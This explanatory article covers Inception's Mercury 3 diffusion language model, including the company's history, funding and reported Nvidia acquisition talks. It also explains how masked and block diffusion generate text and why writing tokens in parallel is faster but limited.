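# Mercury 3, Inception's diffusion language model

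## What is Mercury 3, and who made it?

Mercury 3 is a large language model released on 19 October 2026 by Inception, an AI company in Redwood City, California. Like other language models, it answers questions, writes code and holds conversations, but it works on many words of its answer at once, while most models write one word after another. Inception's launch announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, reports that the model runs at 1,068 tokens per second and can take into account up to one million tokens of text at once. Inception also reports that Mercury 3 outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times faster.

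### The basic terms

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is split into several. English text averages about four tokens for every three words, so 1,068 tokens is roughly 800 words.

Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which calculate how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, pick one, add it to the end, and repeat. Each round takes one pass, or run of the neural network over the text. In the basic procedure, a 500-token answer takes 500 passes, and each pass can start only after the previous one ends, because every new token depends on all the tokens before it.

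A diffusion language model starts with blanks or random tokens in place of the answer. In each pass, it fills in or refines many of them at once, until the whole text is readable.

The term "diffusion" comes from image generation. Constantin (2026) points out in *Inception's Mercury 3* that the model works much like diffusion image generators, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. Diffusion is harder to apply to language. If a pixel is slightly too bright, the next step can adjust it by a small amount, but there is nothing halfway between the words "cat" and "mortgage". Adapting methods for continuous values to discrete tokens is one of the technical problems that Inception's chief executive discussed in the TWIML AI podcast episode *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon* (2026).

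The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can consider at once. It has to fit the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. A window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 English words, or several long novels.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as programming problems with automatic checks or exam questions with an answer key. Developers run several models on the same tasks and compare the scores. The scores depend on the tasks and on settings such as how long each model may reason before it answers, so a claim that one model beats another applies only to the tests and settings used.

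### Inception and its founders

Three academics founded Inception in 2024: Stefano Ermon of Stanford University, who is the chief executive; Aditya Grover of the University of California, Los Angeles; and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell University. Their names and posts appear in a Chinese technology news item, 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (2026).

The founders came to the company from diffusion research. Inception describes them in a press release as researchers "behind foundational diffusion work", and *Inception*, on the business site Pulse 2.0, credits Ermon as a co-inventor of the diffusion techniques used in today's generative media systems. The company bet that diffusion, which had worked well for images, would also work for language, where autoregressive models had no competition. Its team includes researchers and engineers from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft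 and OpenAI, according to its home page. Inception was still issuing press releases from Palo Alto in June 2026, but by October they came from nearby Redwood City.

In November 2025, Inception announced that it had raised $50 million in its latest funding round on record. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the round, joined by Mayfield, Innovation Endeavors, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Microsoft, Snowflake and Databricks. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Andrej Karpathy also invested their own money, Ermon wrote in *The Next Step for dLLMs* (diffusion large language models) on the company's blog. By October 2026, Inception's backers also included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The $50 million is small next to the budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Inception compares with its own.

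### Four models in twenty months

Inception launched its first model as Mercury in February 2025 and now calls it Mercury 1. Ermon describes it as the first commercially available diffusion language model. Later in 2025, Inception released versions for general use and for programming under the same name.

Mercury 2 came out in February 2026 and was, by the company's account, the first diffusion language model built to reason. A reasoning model writes extra tokens to work through a problem before answering. This tends to improve results on hard questions, but an autoregressive model needs another pass for every reasoning token, and the user has to wait for all of them. Inception's main argument for its design is that a model that can write many reasoning tokens at a time can reason for longer with less added delay. Developers can also adjust how much reasoning Mercury 2 does. *Time* magazine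 put the model on its list of the best inventions of 2026.

Inception next released Mercury 2.5, on 8 September 2026. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, the company reported a 40 per cent gain in intelligence over Mercury 2 and said the model was, to its knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained. It added that it had begun training a larger one, which it planned to release in "the coming months". Mercury 3 followed just under six weeks later.

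| Model | Release | Context window (tokens) | Output speed Inception reports (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 1 | February 2025 | 128,000 (versions on sale in November 2025) | over 1,000 |
| Mercury 2 | February 2026 | 128,000 | 1,009 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | 260,000 | 1,107 |
| Mercury 3 | 19 October 2026 | 1,000,000 | 1,068 |

The context window figure for Mercury 1 is the least certain entry. It comes from a news aggregator, Particle News. Its article *inception raises 50 million to scale diffusion llms for code and text* describes the models Inception was selling nine months after the first launch, so the original release may have had a smaller window. The exact speed for Mercury 2 is Inception's own measurement, as reported in The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*.

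The context window grew about eightfold over the life of the family, mostly in the last step. Speed changed little, which Inception counts as an achievement. Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1, and a larger model normally takes longer over each pass. Parameters are the learned numbers in a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Inception describes the new model as "just as fast" as the old one, but the hardware also changed. The company measured Mercury 1 on Nvidia's H100 chips and Mercury 2 on the newer Blackwell generation. For the two latest models, it specifies only Nvidia GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. Better chips may therefore explain some of the steady speed.

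Google DeepMind released its own diffusion language model, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026 (Hiner, 2026, *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*). DiffusionGemma has 26 billion parameters. Inception has not disclosed Mercury 3's parameter count, only its ratio to that of the company's first model.

### What kind of models the two rivals are

OpenAI and Anthropic each sell models in several sizes. The largest are the most capable and the most expensive. The small ones are less capable but faster and cheaper, and companies use them for simple, frequent or urgent work, such as sorting messages or answering routine customer questions. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are two of these small models. Hiner calls them budget models and contrasts them with the two companies' best models, which sell at a steep premium.

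Inception's launch announcement describes Mercury 3 as "on par or better than frontier speed-optimized models". Here, "frontier" can only mean that the rival models come from the leading laboratories. The word usually refers to the most capable AI systems in existence, but "speed-optimized" puts these models in the lower tier. Six weeks earlier, Inception had used the label "cost-optimized frontier models" for the rival models' predecessors, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ermon told Hiner more directly that Mercury 3 is "comparable to the Luna and Haiku models, but it's way faster".

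The comparison therefore sets Inception's best model against economy models from two other companies. This is reasonable, since a customer who needs an answer in under a second will be choosing among fast models like these. But beating Luna and Haiku does not show that Mercury 3 matches the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Inception makes no such general claim. Hiner thinks later diffusion models could catch up with the frontier within a year.

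Inception has compared its models with other companies' small models since at least Mercury 2. It compared Mercury 2 with what it called "GPT Mini-class" models, Mercury 2.5 with the Luna and Haiku models then available, and Mercury 3 with their successors. Small models improve quickly, so Mercury has had to improve as well to keep level with them from one release to the next. The newest comparison also includes GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which Constantin lists alongside the two American models.

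Hiner also argues that Mercury 3 shouldn't be described as a "low-cost model", even though its price is close to those of Luna and Haiku. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their small models as cheaper alternatives to their better ones. Inception has no model above Mercury 3 and is mainly selling speed.

### Where to get it, and who may own it next

Most customers reach Mercury 3 through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its answer. Inception runs one on its own platform. The model is also available through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models from a single account; Baseten, which hosts AI models for businesses; and Vercel, a cloud platform for building websites and apps. The API uses the same format as OpenAI's, so developers can switch a program from an OpenAI model to Mercury 3 without rewriting it. Inception also has a chat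 page for people who only want to try the model.

Inception has several specialised products alongside Mercury 3, its flagship. Mercury Voice is for spoken conversation, where a caller hears every delay as a pause. Mercury Decide sorts large volumes of material into categories. Mercury Router, which Inception previewed in September, sends each request to whichever model offers the best mix of quality, speed and cost, including models from other companies. As of early December 2026, Mercury 3 still appears to be Inception's newest general-purpose model.

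Around 20 November 2026, the technology news site The Information first reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Inception, citing three people with knowledge of the discussions (*Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million*). The proposed price of at least $500 million is ten times what Inception raised in a funding round a year earlier. Nvidia's venture arm took part in that round, the Mercury models run on Nvidia chips, and an Nvidia product manager praised Mercury 2.5 in a statement for its launch.

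Nvidia seems interested in both Inception's technology and its staff. 星島日報's *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026), a report in a Chinese-language daily in the United States, says Nvidia expects Inception's diffusion models and employees to help it develop Nemotron, a family of open models it offers to businesses and governments as an alternative to closed systems. The report also says that Microsoft, another of Inception's investors, showed interest in a similar deal at an earlier stage, and it mentions performance bonuses for the employees who would move to Nvidia.

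凤凰网 reports that all three founders are expected to join Nvidia if the sale goes through, and that the team might extend diffusion methods to robots and other machines that act in the physical world. When the news broke, neither company had commented publicly, and it was undecided whether Mercury would continue as an independent product. Neither company appears to have announced a completed deal since.

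## How does a diffusion language model write text?

Diffusion models first succeeded with images. During training, software repeatedly adds a little random noise to every pixel of a photograph until nothing of the picture remains. A neural network learns to estimate the clean picture from a noisy one. To generate a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in stages. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains that many small steps are far simpler than producing everything at once. Volodymyr Kuleshov, the tutorial's first author, is one of Inception's three founders.

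Diffusion language models follow the same plan. Researchers call the destructive half the forward process and the learned half the reverse process. Text needs a different kind of noise.

### Noise for text

Image diffusion makes an image noisy by adding small random numbers to its pixel values. This doesn't work for tokens, because there are no values between one token and another.

*Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (Austin, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) corrupts text by substituting tokens instead of adding noise. At each step of the forward process, every token has some chance of turning into a different one, set by a table of probabilities with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. After enough steps, the text must reach a known random state with no trace of the original, because generation starts from that state. The software must also be able to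 produce any stage of the corruption directly, since simulating every earlier step would make training too slow.

The team tried three such tables on text. The first, uniform noise, replaces a token with any other token at random. The second favours tokens with related meanings, so "dog" might become "cat". The third, masking, replaces a token with a blank symbol, which then stays blank. Masking gave the best results in a test on Wikipedia text, where the models generated text letter by letter. Masking also shows the network which tokens are damaged, whereas under uniform noise a wrong word looks like any other word.

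### Training on blanks

Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reduced masking to a simple form, and most open diffusion language models now build on it. One round of training goes like this:

1. The software takes a passage of real text and draws a masking level *t* at random between 0 and 1.
2. It masks each token independently with probability *t*. At *t* = 0.25, about a quarter of the passage disappears.
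3. The network receives the partly blank passage and calculates, for every blank, how likely each token in the vocabulary is to belong there.
4. The software compares these predictions with the hidden tokens and adjusts the network's parameters slightly, so that the correct tokens become more likely.

The network can use every visible token, on both sides of a blank. An autoregressive model uses only the tokens to the left.

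Google's BERT, a 2018 model for analysing text, learned to fill in blanks in much the same way, but with a fixed share of tokens masked. That training includes little text that is almost entirely blank, the state in which generation starts. Drawing a new *t* for each passage varies the masked share, so training covers everything from one missing word to a missing page.

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, who built the open model LLaDA, write it in a form that comes to this for a single passage:

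loss = average over *t* of [ (1/*t*) × sum over the masked tokens of −log *p*(correct token | visible tokens) ]

Here *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that was actually in that position. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 0 if the network was certain of the correct token (*p* = 1), 0.69 if *p* was 0.5, and 4.6 if *p* was 0.01.

The factor 1/*t* corrects for the number of blanks. In an eight-token passage, a level of 0.25 leaves about two blanks, and the formula multiplies their sum by 4. A level of 0.75 leaves about six, and the multiplier is 1.33. Both results are on the scale of all eight tokens.

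### Why the loss is a bound on likelihood

This weighting also ensures that the loss is never lower than −log of the probability that the model assigns to the whole passage. Autoregressive models train directly on that probability, called the likelihood. A low diffusion loss therefore guarantees that the model assigns high probability to real text, as a good autoregressive model does.

Sahoo and colleagues derive the bound from the general theory of diffusion, but there is a shorter derivation. In it, each token goes blank at its own random time between 0 and 1, so at time *t* each token is blank with probability *t*, as in training. When time runs backwards from 1 to 0, the tokens return one at a time, with every order equally likely.

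A token contributes to the loss at level *t* only if it is blank, which happens with probability *t*. The formula multiplies that contribution by 1/*t*, which cancels the probability, so every level between 0 and 1 gets equal weight. The level at which the token is restored is also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average contribution is therefore the average of −log *p* when it is restored, given the tokens already restored. Adding up all the tokens gives the −log probability of writing the passage one token at a time, averaged over every possible order.

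The model's probability for the passage is the average of its probabilities over the same orders, while the loss averages their negative logarithms. Suppose a two-token text has probability 0.10 when the model writes it left to right and 0.05 when it writes it right to left. The model's probability for the text is the mean, 0.075, and −log 0.075 is 2.59. The loss is the mean of −log 0.10 and −log 0.05, which are 2.30 and 3.00, so it is 2.65, slightly above the exact value of 2.59. The loss is never below the exact value, and it equals it only if every order gives the text the same probability.

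Researchers usually convert the loss per token into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard collection of English sentences, Sahoo and colleagues' masked diffusion model reached a perplexity of at most 23.00, against 20.86 for an autoregressive model trained on a similar amount of text. The diffusion model's figure is an upper bound, so its true perplexity may be lower. The earlier masking model by Austin and colleagues had scored 76.90, though it was smaller. Sahoo and colleagues attribute most of their gain over that model to better engineering, such as a larger vocabulary and a more modern network, and less to the simpler formula.

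### Writing a sentence in four passes

To generate text, the software puts a row of blanks after the user's question and runs the network, which predicts a token for every blank. The software keeps some of these predictions, leaves the other positions blank, and runs the network again on the result. In the basic scheme, the software never changes a token it has already filled in.

The masking levels determine how many predictions the model keeps in each pass. The level is the share of the text that should be blank, so to lower it from *t* to *s*, the model keeps its prediction for each blank with probability (*t* − *s*)/*t*. The operator chooses the number of passes. With four equal steps, the levels are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

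Suppose that a user asks what Ana does on Saturdays, and that the answer has eight tokens, counting the full stop. It might develop like this:

| Pass | Masking level | Chance that each blank fills | Text after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | 1 to 0.75 | 1/4 | □ □ □ □ □ the □ . |
| 2 | 0.75 to 0.5 | 1/3 | □ □ □ bread □ the market . |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.25 | 1/2 | She □ □ bread at the market . |
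| 4 | 0.25 to 0 | 1 | She sells fresh bread at the market . |

In the first pass, the network's input is just the question and eight blanks. It can predict with fair confidence that the last token is a full stop, but many words could fill the third position. The software keeps two of the network's eight predictions and discards the rest. By the fourth pass, the network has six of the eight tokens, and only a few pairs of words make sense between "She" and "bread at the market".

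Each pass in the table fills two blanks, which is the average. The real number varies because the basic scheme decides separately for each blank. The first pass fills exactly two blanks about 31 per cent of the time and none about 10 per cent of the time. If a pass fills none, the next pass has the same input, so Sahoo and colleagues' software can reuse the old predictions without running the network again.

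An autoregressive model would need eight passes for this sentence, twice as many as the diffusion model used. With only two passes, the diffusion model would fill four blanks at a time and have less information for filling each one.

### Choosing which tokens to keep

The basic scheme randomly chooses which blanks to fill, without using the probabilities the network gives its predictions. Suppose that in the first pass the network's top prediction for the last position is a full stop, with a probability of 0.97, and its top prediction for the third position is "fresh", with a probability of only 0.08. The scheme is as likely to fix "fresh" in place as the full stop.

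A better rule is to keep the predictions with the highest probability and leave the doubtful positions for later, when more of the sentence is there to guide them. LLaDA can do this by filling in every blank at each step, then blanking out the least probable of the new predictions again. In theory, the predictions to blank out should be chosen at random, because training masks tokens at random and generation is supposed to reverse that process. But choosing by probability works much better on actual tasks, according to *MDPO* (2025), a paper on the differences between how these models train and how they generate.

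Other samplers measure confidence by entropy, which is low when one token is much more probable than the rest and high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens. Kuleshov and colleagues report that every open diffusion language model uses some rule of this kind.

### Correcting mistakes

Even with a good rule for choosing tokens, the basic scheme can't change a token once it has filled it in. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a sentence that could begin either "They sell" or "She sells". The network predicts each position separately, so a single pass that fills both can produce "She sell". Later passes keep the error because training never included an example of a visible token that needed changing.

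Remasking lets the model revise tokens it has already filled in. In each pass, every visible token has a small probability, σ, of becoming blank again. If "sell" goes blank while "She" remains, the network predicts the verb again with its subject visible, and "sells" is now the likely result.

Remasking turns some visible tokens back into blanks, so the existing blanks must fill slightly faster to keep to the overall schedule. The probability of filling each blank rises from (*t* − *s*)/*t* to (*t* − *s* + σ(1 − *t*))/*t*. In the third pass of the example, four tokens are visible and four are blank. With σ at 0.1, an average of 0.4 visible tokens go blank. Each existing blank fills with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, which adds an average of 2.4 tokens, so the net gain is still two. In the final pass, σ must be zero because any token remasked then would stay blank in the answer.

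The method needs no new training. Its loss is the ordinary masked diffusion loss with different weights, so Wang and colleagues could apply the method to an already trained network. They also tried several ways of setting σ. In one, σ is higher for tokens that the network was unsure of when it filled them in. In another, the software fills in much of the text without remasking, then holds the masking level steady for some passes while it blanks and rewrites parts of the text, and finally fills in the remaining blanks.

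Wang and colleagues tested remasking on texts of 1,024 tokens. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles human writing. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04. With remasking, the score was 0.40 after 1,024 passes and 0.66 after 4,096, while an autoregressive model scored 0.76. Remasking therefore closed much of the gap, but the best result took four passes per token, and an autoregressive model needs only one. The experiment is good evidence that extra passes can improve quality, but it does not show that a diffusion model can be fast and accurate at the same time. With few passes, quality did fall less with remasking than with other samplers.

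Papers on diffusion language models use "remasking" in two senses. In the original LLaDA procedure, it means blanking out only predictions that the network made in the current pass. *MDPO* points out that tokens kept from earlier passes are never blanked out, so their errors stay. *MDPO*'s own version ranks positions by the highest confidence each has reached so far, which lets the software blank out tokens from earlier passes too.

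Uniform noise avoids the problem. A model that uses it starts from a row of random tokens and has no blanks at any stage. Any token might be wrong, so the network learns to check and replace tokens at every position, and every pass includes correction. Google's DiffusionGemma works this way. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, uniform noise allows faster generation, but masked models typically train faster and reach better perplexities.

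### Writing in blocks

The process described so far starts with a fixed number of blanks, but the length of a chatbot's answer isn't known in advance. One workaround, which LLaDA uses, is to lay out plenty of blanks and train the network to fill the unused ones with a token that marks the end of the text. This wastes computation on short answers, and an answer still can't be longer than its row of blanks.

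*Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combines diffusion with the autoregressive method. Its model divides the text into blocks of equal length and writes them in order. It writes each block by diffusion, starting from blanks and refining all the positions in parallel, with the finished blocks as context. With blocks of four, the model would finish "She sells fresh bread" in the example sentence before starting on "at the market" and the full stop. The model can keep adding blocks until the answer ends, so the length no longer has to be set in advance. In the paper's tests, the model wrote texts longer than any it had trained on.

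Working in blocks also avoids repeated calculation. For each token, the network computes intermediate results, known as keys and values, which it uses when it processes other tokens. An autoregressive model stores them because earlier tokens never change. In plain diffusion, a change anywhere can affect the results everywhere, so the network has to recompute them in each pass. In block diffusion, a finished block no longer changes and does not depend on later blocks, so the software runs the network over it once more, stores its keys and values, and uses them for the rest of the answer.

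Training has to match this arrangement, so when the network is trained on a block, the earlier blocks must be intact and the current one partly masked. Arriola and colleagues train on all the blocks at once by feeding the network a clean copy and a masked copy of the text, joined end to end, and restricting which tokens can influence which.

The block size determines how closely the model resembles either method. If one block covers the whole text, the model is an ordinary diffusion model. If each block holds a single token, the model writes one token at a time, and in theory its loss is the same as an autoregressive model's. Arriola and colleagues tested single-token blocks and measured a perplexity of at most 25.56, compared with 22.88 for the autoregressive model. They traced the difference to the random masking level. On average, half of the tokens are visible in each round of training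 and contribute nothing to the training signal, which makes it noisier. When they masked every token in every round, the perplexity fell to 22.88, matching the autoregressive model. For larger blocks, they adjusted the range of masking levels to reduce the same noise.

*Set Diffusion* (Arriola and Kuleshov, 2026) notes that a model that writes in blocks must complete each block before starting the next, which limits how much it can write in parallel. With the basic method, the model also can't go back to fill a gap or correct a mistake in an earlier block.

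### What Inception has disclosed

Inception has published one technical account of its method, *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda et al., 2025), whose authors include all three founders. The paper describes two early programming models, Mercury Coder Mini and Mercury Coder Small, which were trained to predict several tokens in parallel.

The account describes a forward process that turns text into noise over a series of steps, and a reverse process in which the network changes many tokens at once and works from a coarse answer to a fine one. In each pass, the network estimates the clean text from the noisy text, and the software uses that estimate to produce a slightly less noisy version. The noisy versions, like the clean text, consist of tokens, so Mercury belongs with the methods in this section. Another line of research converts words into continuous numbers and adds the kind of noise used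 in image diffusion to those numbers.

Like the loss above, this one is an average over noise levels of −log *p* multiplied by a weight for each level. Khanna and colleagues do not specify the weight. With masking and a weight of 1/*t*, their formula would be exactly the masked diffusion loss, but with another weight it might no longer be a bound on the likelihood.

The network is a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Khanna and colleagues stress that diffusion determines how a network is trained and how it generates text, but does not limit its internal structure. A proprietary program runs the model and adjusts the balance between speed and quality according to demand.

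Inception's most specific clue is that its methods extend those in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023), by Lou, Meng and Inception's Stefano Ermon. The paper starts from a mathematical fact about running a random process backwards. The rate at which a noisy text *x* should change into another text *y* depends only on the rate at which the forward process turns *y* into *x* and on how probable *y* is compared with *x*. The network therefore needs only the ratios of probabilities for pairs of texts that differ in one token. It never has to calculate the probability of a text, which would involve a sum over all possible texts.

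To train such a network, Lou and colleagues devised a loss called score entropy. For a true ratio *r* and an estimate *s*, it equals *s* − *r* log *s* + *r*(log *r* − 1). The loss is zero when the estimate is correct and positive otherwise. It grows without limit as *s* approaches zero, which keeps the estimates positive, as ratios of probabilities must be. An earlier method used the squared error, which does not penalise zero or negative estimates enough, and its training was unstable. The true ratios are unknown, but Lou and colleagues proved that the software can instead use ratios that it calculates from the clean training text and the known noise.

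Lou and colleagues tested both masking and uniform noise, so this ancestry does not settle which one Mercury uses. With masking, their ratios are the network's predictions for each blank multiplied by the known factor (1 − *t*)/*t*, so the method is very close to the one that Sahoo and colleagues later simplified.

Inception has also advertised that diffusion models can correct errors, edit their own output and generate tokens in any order. If Mercury does all of this, it must go beyond the basic masking scheme, which can't revise a token. Remasking, uniform noise or training the network to overwrite visible tokens would each allow revision, but Inception has not said which it uses.

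Other companies' models are no guide either, since they differ on nearly every choice. Kuleshov and colleagues list how three families of open models work:

| Model family | Noise | Tokens per block | Rule for keeping tokens | Correction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Masking | 32 | Highest confidence | Remasking and self-correction |
| DiffusionGemma (Google) | Uniform | 256 | Limit on entropy | Built into uniform noise |
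| Nemotron Diffusion (Nvidia) | Masking | 16 | Highest confidence | Remasking and self-correction |
| Mercury 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The last row is not in their list. Their tutorial discusses Mercury's speed and quality but does not break the model down into components as it does for the other models. Kuleshov co-authored the papers on simple masked diffusion, remasking and block diffusion, so Inception has the expertise to use all three, but this does not show that its products use them.

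Inception has published even less about Mercury 3. The launch announcement calls it a diffusion model and gives its speed, price and context window, but does not describe how it generates text. The 2025 account covers models less than a fortieth of Mercury 3's size, released about twenty months earlier, and Inception may have changed the noise, the loss or the sampling procedure since then. Mercury 3 probably still refines many tokens in each pass, because that is what Inception means by diffusion. The company has not disclosed how many tokens the model finalizes in a pass, or how many passes an answer takes.

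## Why can parallel writing be faster, and what limits it?

A graphics chip stores a model's weights, or parameters, in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units in every pass. When an autoregressive model serves a single user, each pass produces one token, and moving the weights takes far longer than calculating with them.

Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025) analyse this for Nvidia's A6000 chip in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*. The chip can perform about 155 trillion operations per second, or roughly 200 for every byte it reads from memory. An autoregressive model with one user needs about one operation per byte, because a weight usually takes up two bytes and each new token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight. On this estimate, more than 99 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused.

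### A worked case

As a hypothetical example, with figures that do not describe Mercury 3, suppose a model must read 40 GB of weights in each pass and the chip's memory delivers 8 TB per second. Reading the weights takes 40 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second, or 5 milliseconds, so the chip can complete at most 200 passes per second. At one token per pass, the user gets at most 200 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. At five tokens per pass, the limit is 1,000 tokens per second.

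The second figure depends on a pass over many positions taking no longer than a pass over one. This is roughly true while the arithmetic units have spare capacity. In many current models, each token uses only some of the weights, so only those weights have to be read.

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) provides an unusually direct test of the argument because it compares two models with nearly the same network. Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, to write by diffusion in blocks of 256 tokens. On a single Nvidia H100 with one user, Gemma 4 produced 204 tokens per second and DiffusionGemma produced 1,456, about seven times as many.

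A DiffusionGemma pass handles 256 positions but took the chip only 3.2 times as long as a one-token pass. An average pass took 13.56 milliseconds and yielded 19.74 finished tokens, or 1,456 tokens per second. Much of the extra time comes from the structure of Gemma 4, which divides parts of its network into 128 "experts" and uses eight of them for each token. Together, the 256 tokens in a block use about 84 different experts, so the chip has to read many more weights than it does for one token. Google expects a smaller slowdown in a network without experts.

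### Tokens that do not know about each other

A diffusion model can finish many tokens in one pass only because it chooses each one separately. Suppose a sentence has two blanks for a city's name, and "New York" and "San Diego" are equally likely. The network correctly gives "New" and "San" a probability of one half each in the first blank, and does the same for "York" and "Diego" in the second. If the software fills both blanks in the same pass, the four combinations are equally likely, so half the time the result is "New Diego" or "San York". If it fills one blank first, the network can use that word in the next pass to complete the name correctly.

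The network made no mistake in this example, so better training on the same probabilities would not help. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem using total correlation, which is the sum of the tokens' individual uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. Each blank in the example has two equally likely words, which is one bit of uncertainty. The pair has only two valid outcomes, so its joint uncertainty is also one bit. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. *ParallelBench* proves that the gap between the model's output and real text, measured in bits, is at least the total correlation summed over the passes. With the best possible grouping of tokens, this minimum gap never increases as the number of passes grows, and it reaches zero at one token per pass.

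How much this matters depends on the task. Copying a list has a total correlation of zero, because the input determines every token. Shuffling a list is much harder in parallel, because a name that appears in one position must not appear in another. By Kang and colleagues' formula, a perfect model shuffles a list of ten names correctly only 25 per cent of the time if it places two names per pass, and about once in 2,800 attempts if it places all ten at once.

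### When a few passes are enough

Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* that the number of passes a masked diffusion model needs depends on how success is measured. One measure is perplexity, which reflects how plausible the text is token by token. For simple artificial languages, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, they prove that a model can get close to the best possible perplexity without needing more passes for longer texts.

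Feng and colleagues then consider the probability that a text contains any error at all, the relevant measure for a proof or a program, where one wrong step can spoil the result. They construct a language with 16 symbols in which more than half of the generated texts contain an error unless the number of passes grows at least in proportion to length. This probability can be high even when errors are rare. If every stretch of 20 tokens has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, a text of 2,000 tokens has only a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct, even though almost all of its tokens will be right.

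Their experiments follow the same pattern. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models matched the perplexity of autoregressive ones in about 64 passes and were 1.57 times as fast. Even with 2,048 passes, they wrote some invalid texts, while the autoregressive models wrote none. On English texts of 1,024 tokens, a small diffusion model matched the perplexity of GPT-2 medium, an older model of similar size, in 32 passes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, another diffusion model's accuracy fell sharply when it used fewer passes than tokens.

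Feng and colleagues conclude that diffusion has no efficiency advantage where the whole text must be correct. That goes further than their theorem, which covers only one constructed language and how the number of passes grows with text length. DiffusionGemma's passes also grow in proportion to length, since it writes block after block, but it needs only about one pass per 20 tokens. The 2025 experiments also used mathematics models that were small and weak by current standards.

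Google's results give a better idea of how much parallel writing lowers a capable model's scores. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, so Google could test the same weights both ways. All the scores below are percentages, measured with reasoning switched on.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | Tokens per pass by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
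| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 23.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 23.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (harder programs) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 18.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 19.3 |

Writing 23 tokens per pass barely lowers DiffusionGemma's score on school mathematics, but on competition mathematics it scores 15 points lower than the same weights writing one token at a time. Choosing tokens independently is probably not the only cause, because the model also reasons more briefly when it writes by diffusion, and Google trained it specifically for speed.

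### Tests built to expose the problem

Ordinary benchmarks contain few tasks like shuffling, so Kang and colleagues built their own set of 17. Some involve a queue of customers, others are writing tasks scored for grammar, and two are number puzzles. They tested LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, on most of the tasks.

Two of the queue tasks separate the effect of parallel writing from lack of ability. In one, the model must replace the customer at a stated position. LLaDA 1.5 got fewer than half of these right when it wrote one token at a time, but its accuracy stayed steady as it wrote more tokens per pass. In the other, the model may replace any one customer. Its accuracy was nearly perfect at one token per pass but fell quickly as it wrote more, because the right token at each position depends on whether the replacement has already happened somewhere else. Extra training on the tasks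 raised accuracy on the first to nearly 100 per cent, even in parallel. As the theory predicts, it did not prevent the decline on the second.

Kang and colleagues also tested the 2025 version of Inception's Mercury on queues of 5 to 20 names. It reversed the order almost perfectly but failed at shuffling, and its accuracy dropped sharply as the queues got longer. Autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing. Inception's software evidently did not slow down enough when the tokens depended on each other. Mercury 3 is much larger and newer, and may handle this better.

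### Deciding how much to write at once

The usual remedy is to let the number of tokens per pass vary. *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every prediction whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, and leaves the rest blank. If no prediction qualifies, it keeps the most probable one. In the city example, every word has a probability of 0.5, so it fills only one blank before the next pass. With this rule, LLaDA averaged 3.25 tokens per pass on GSM8K, with an accuracy of 79.2 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent at one token per pass.

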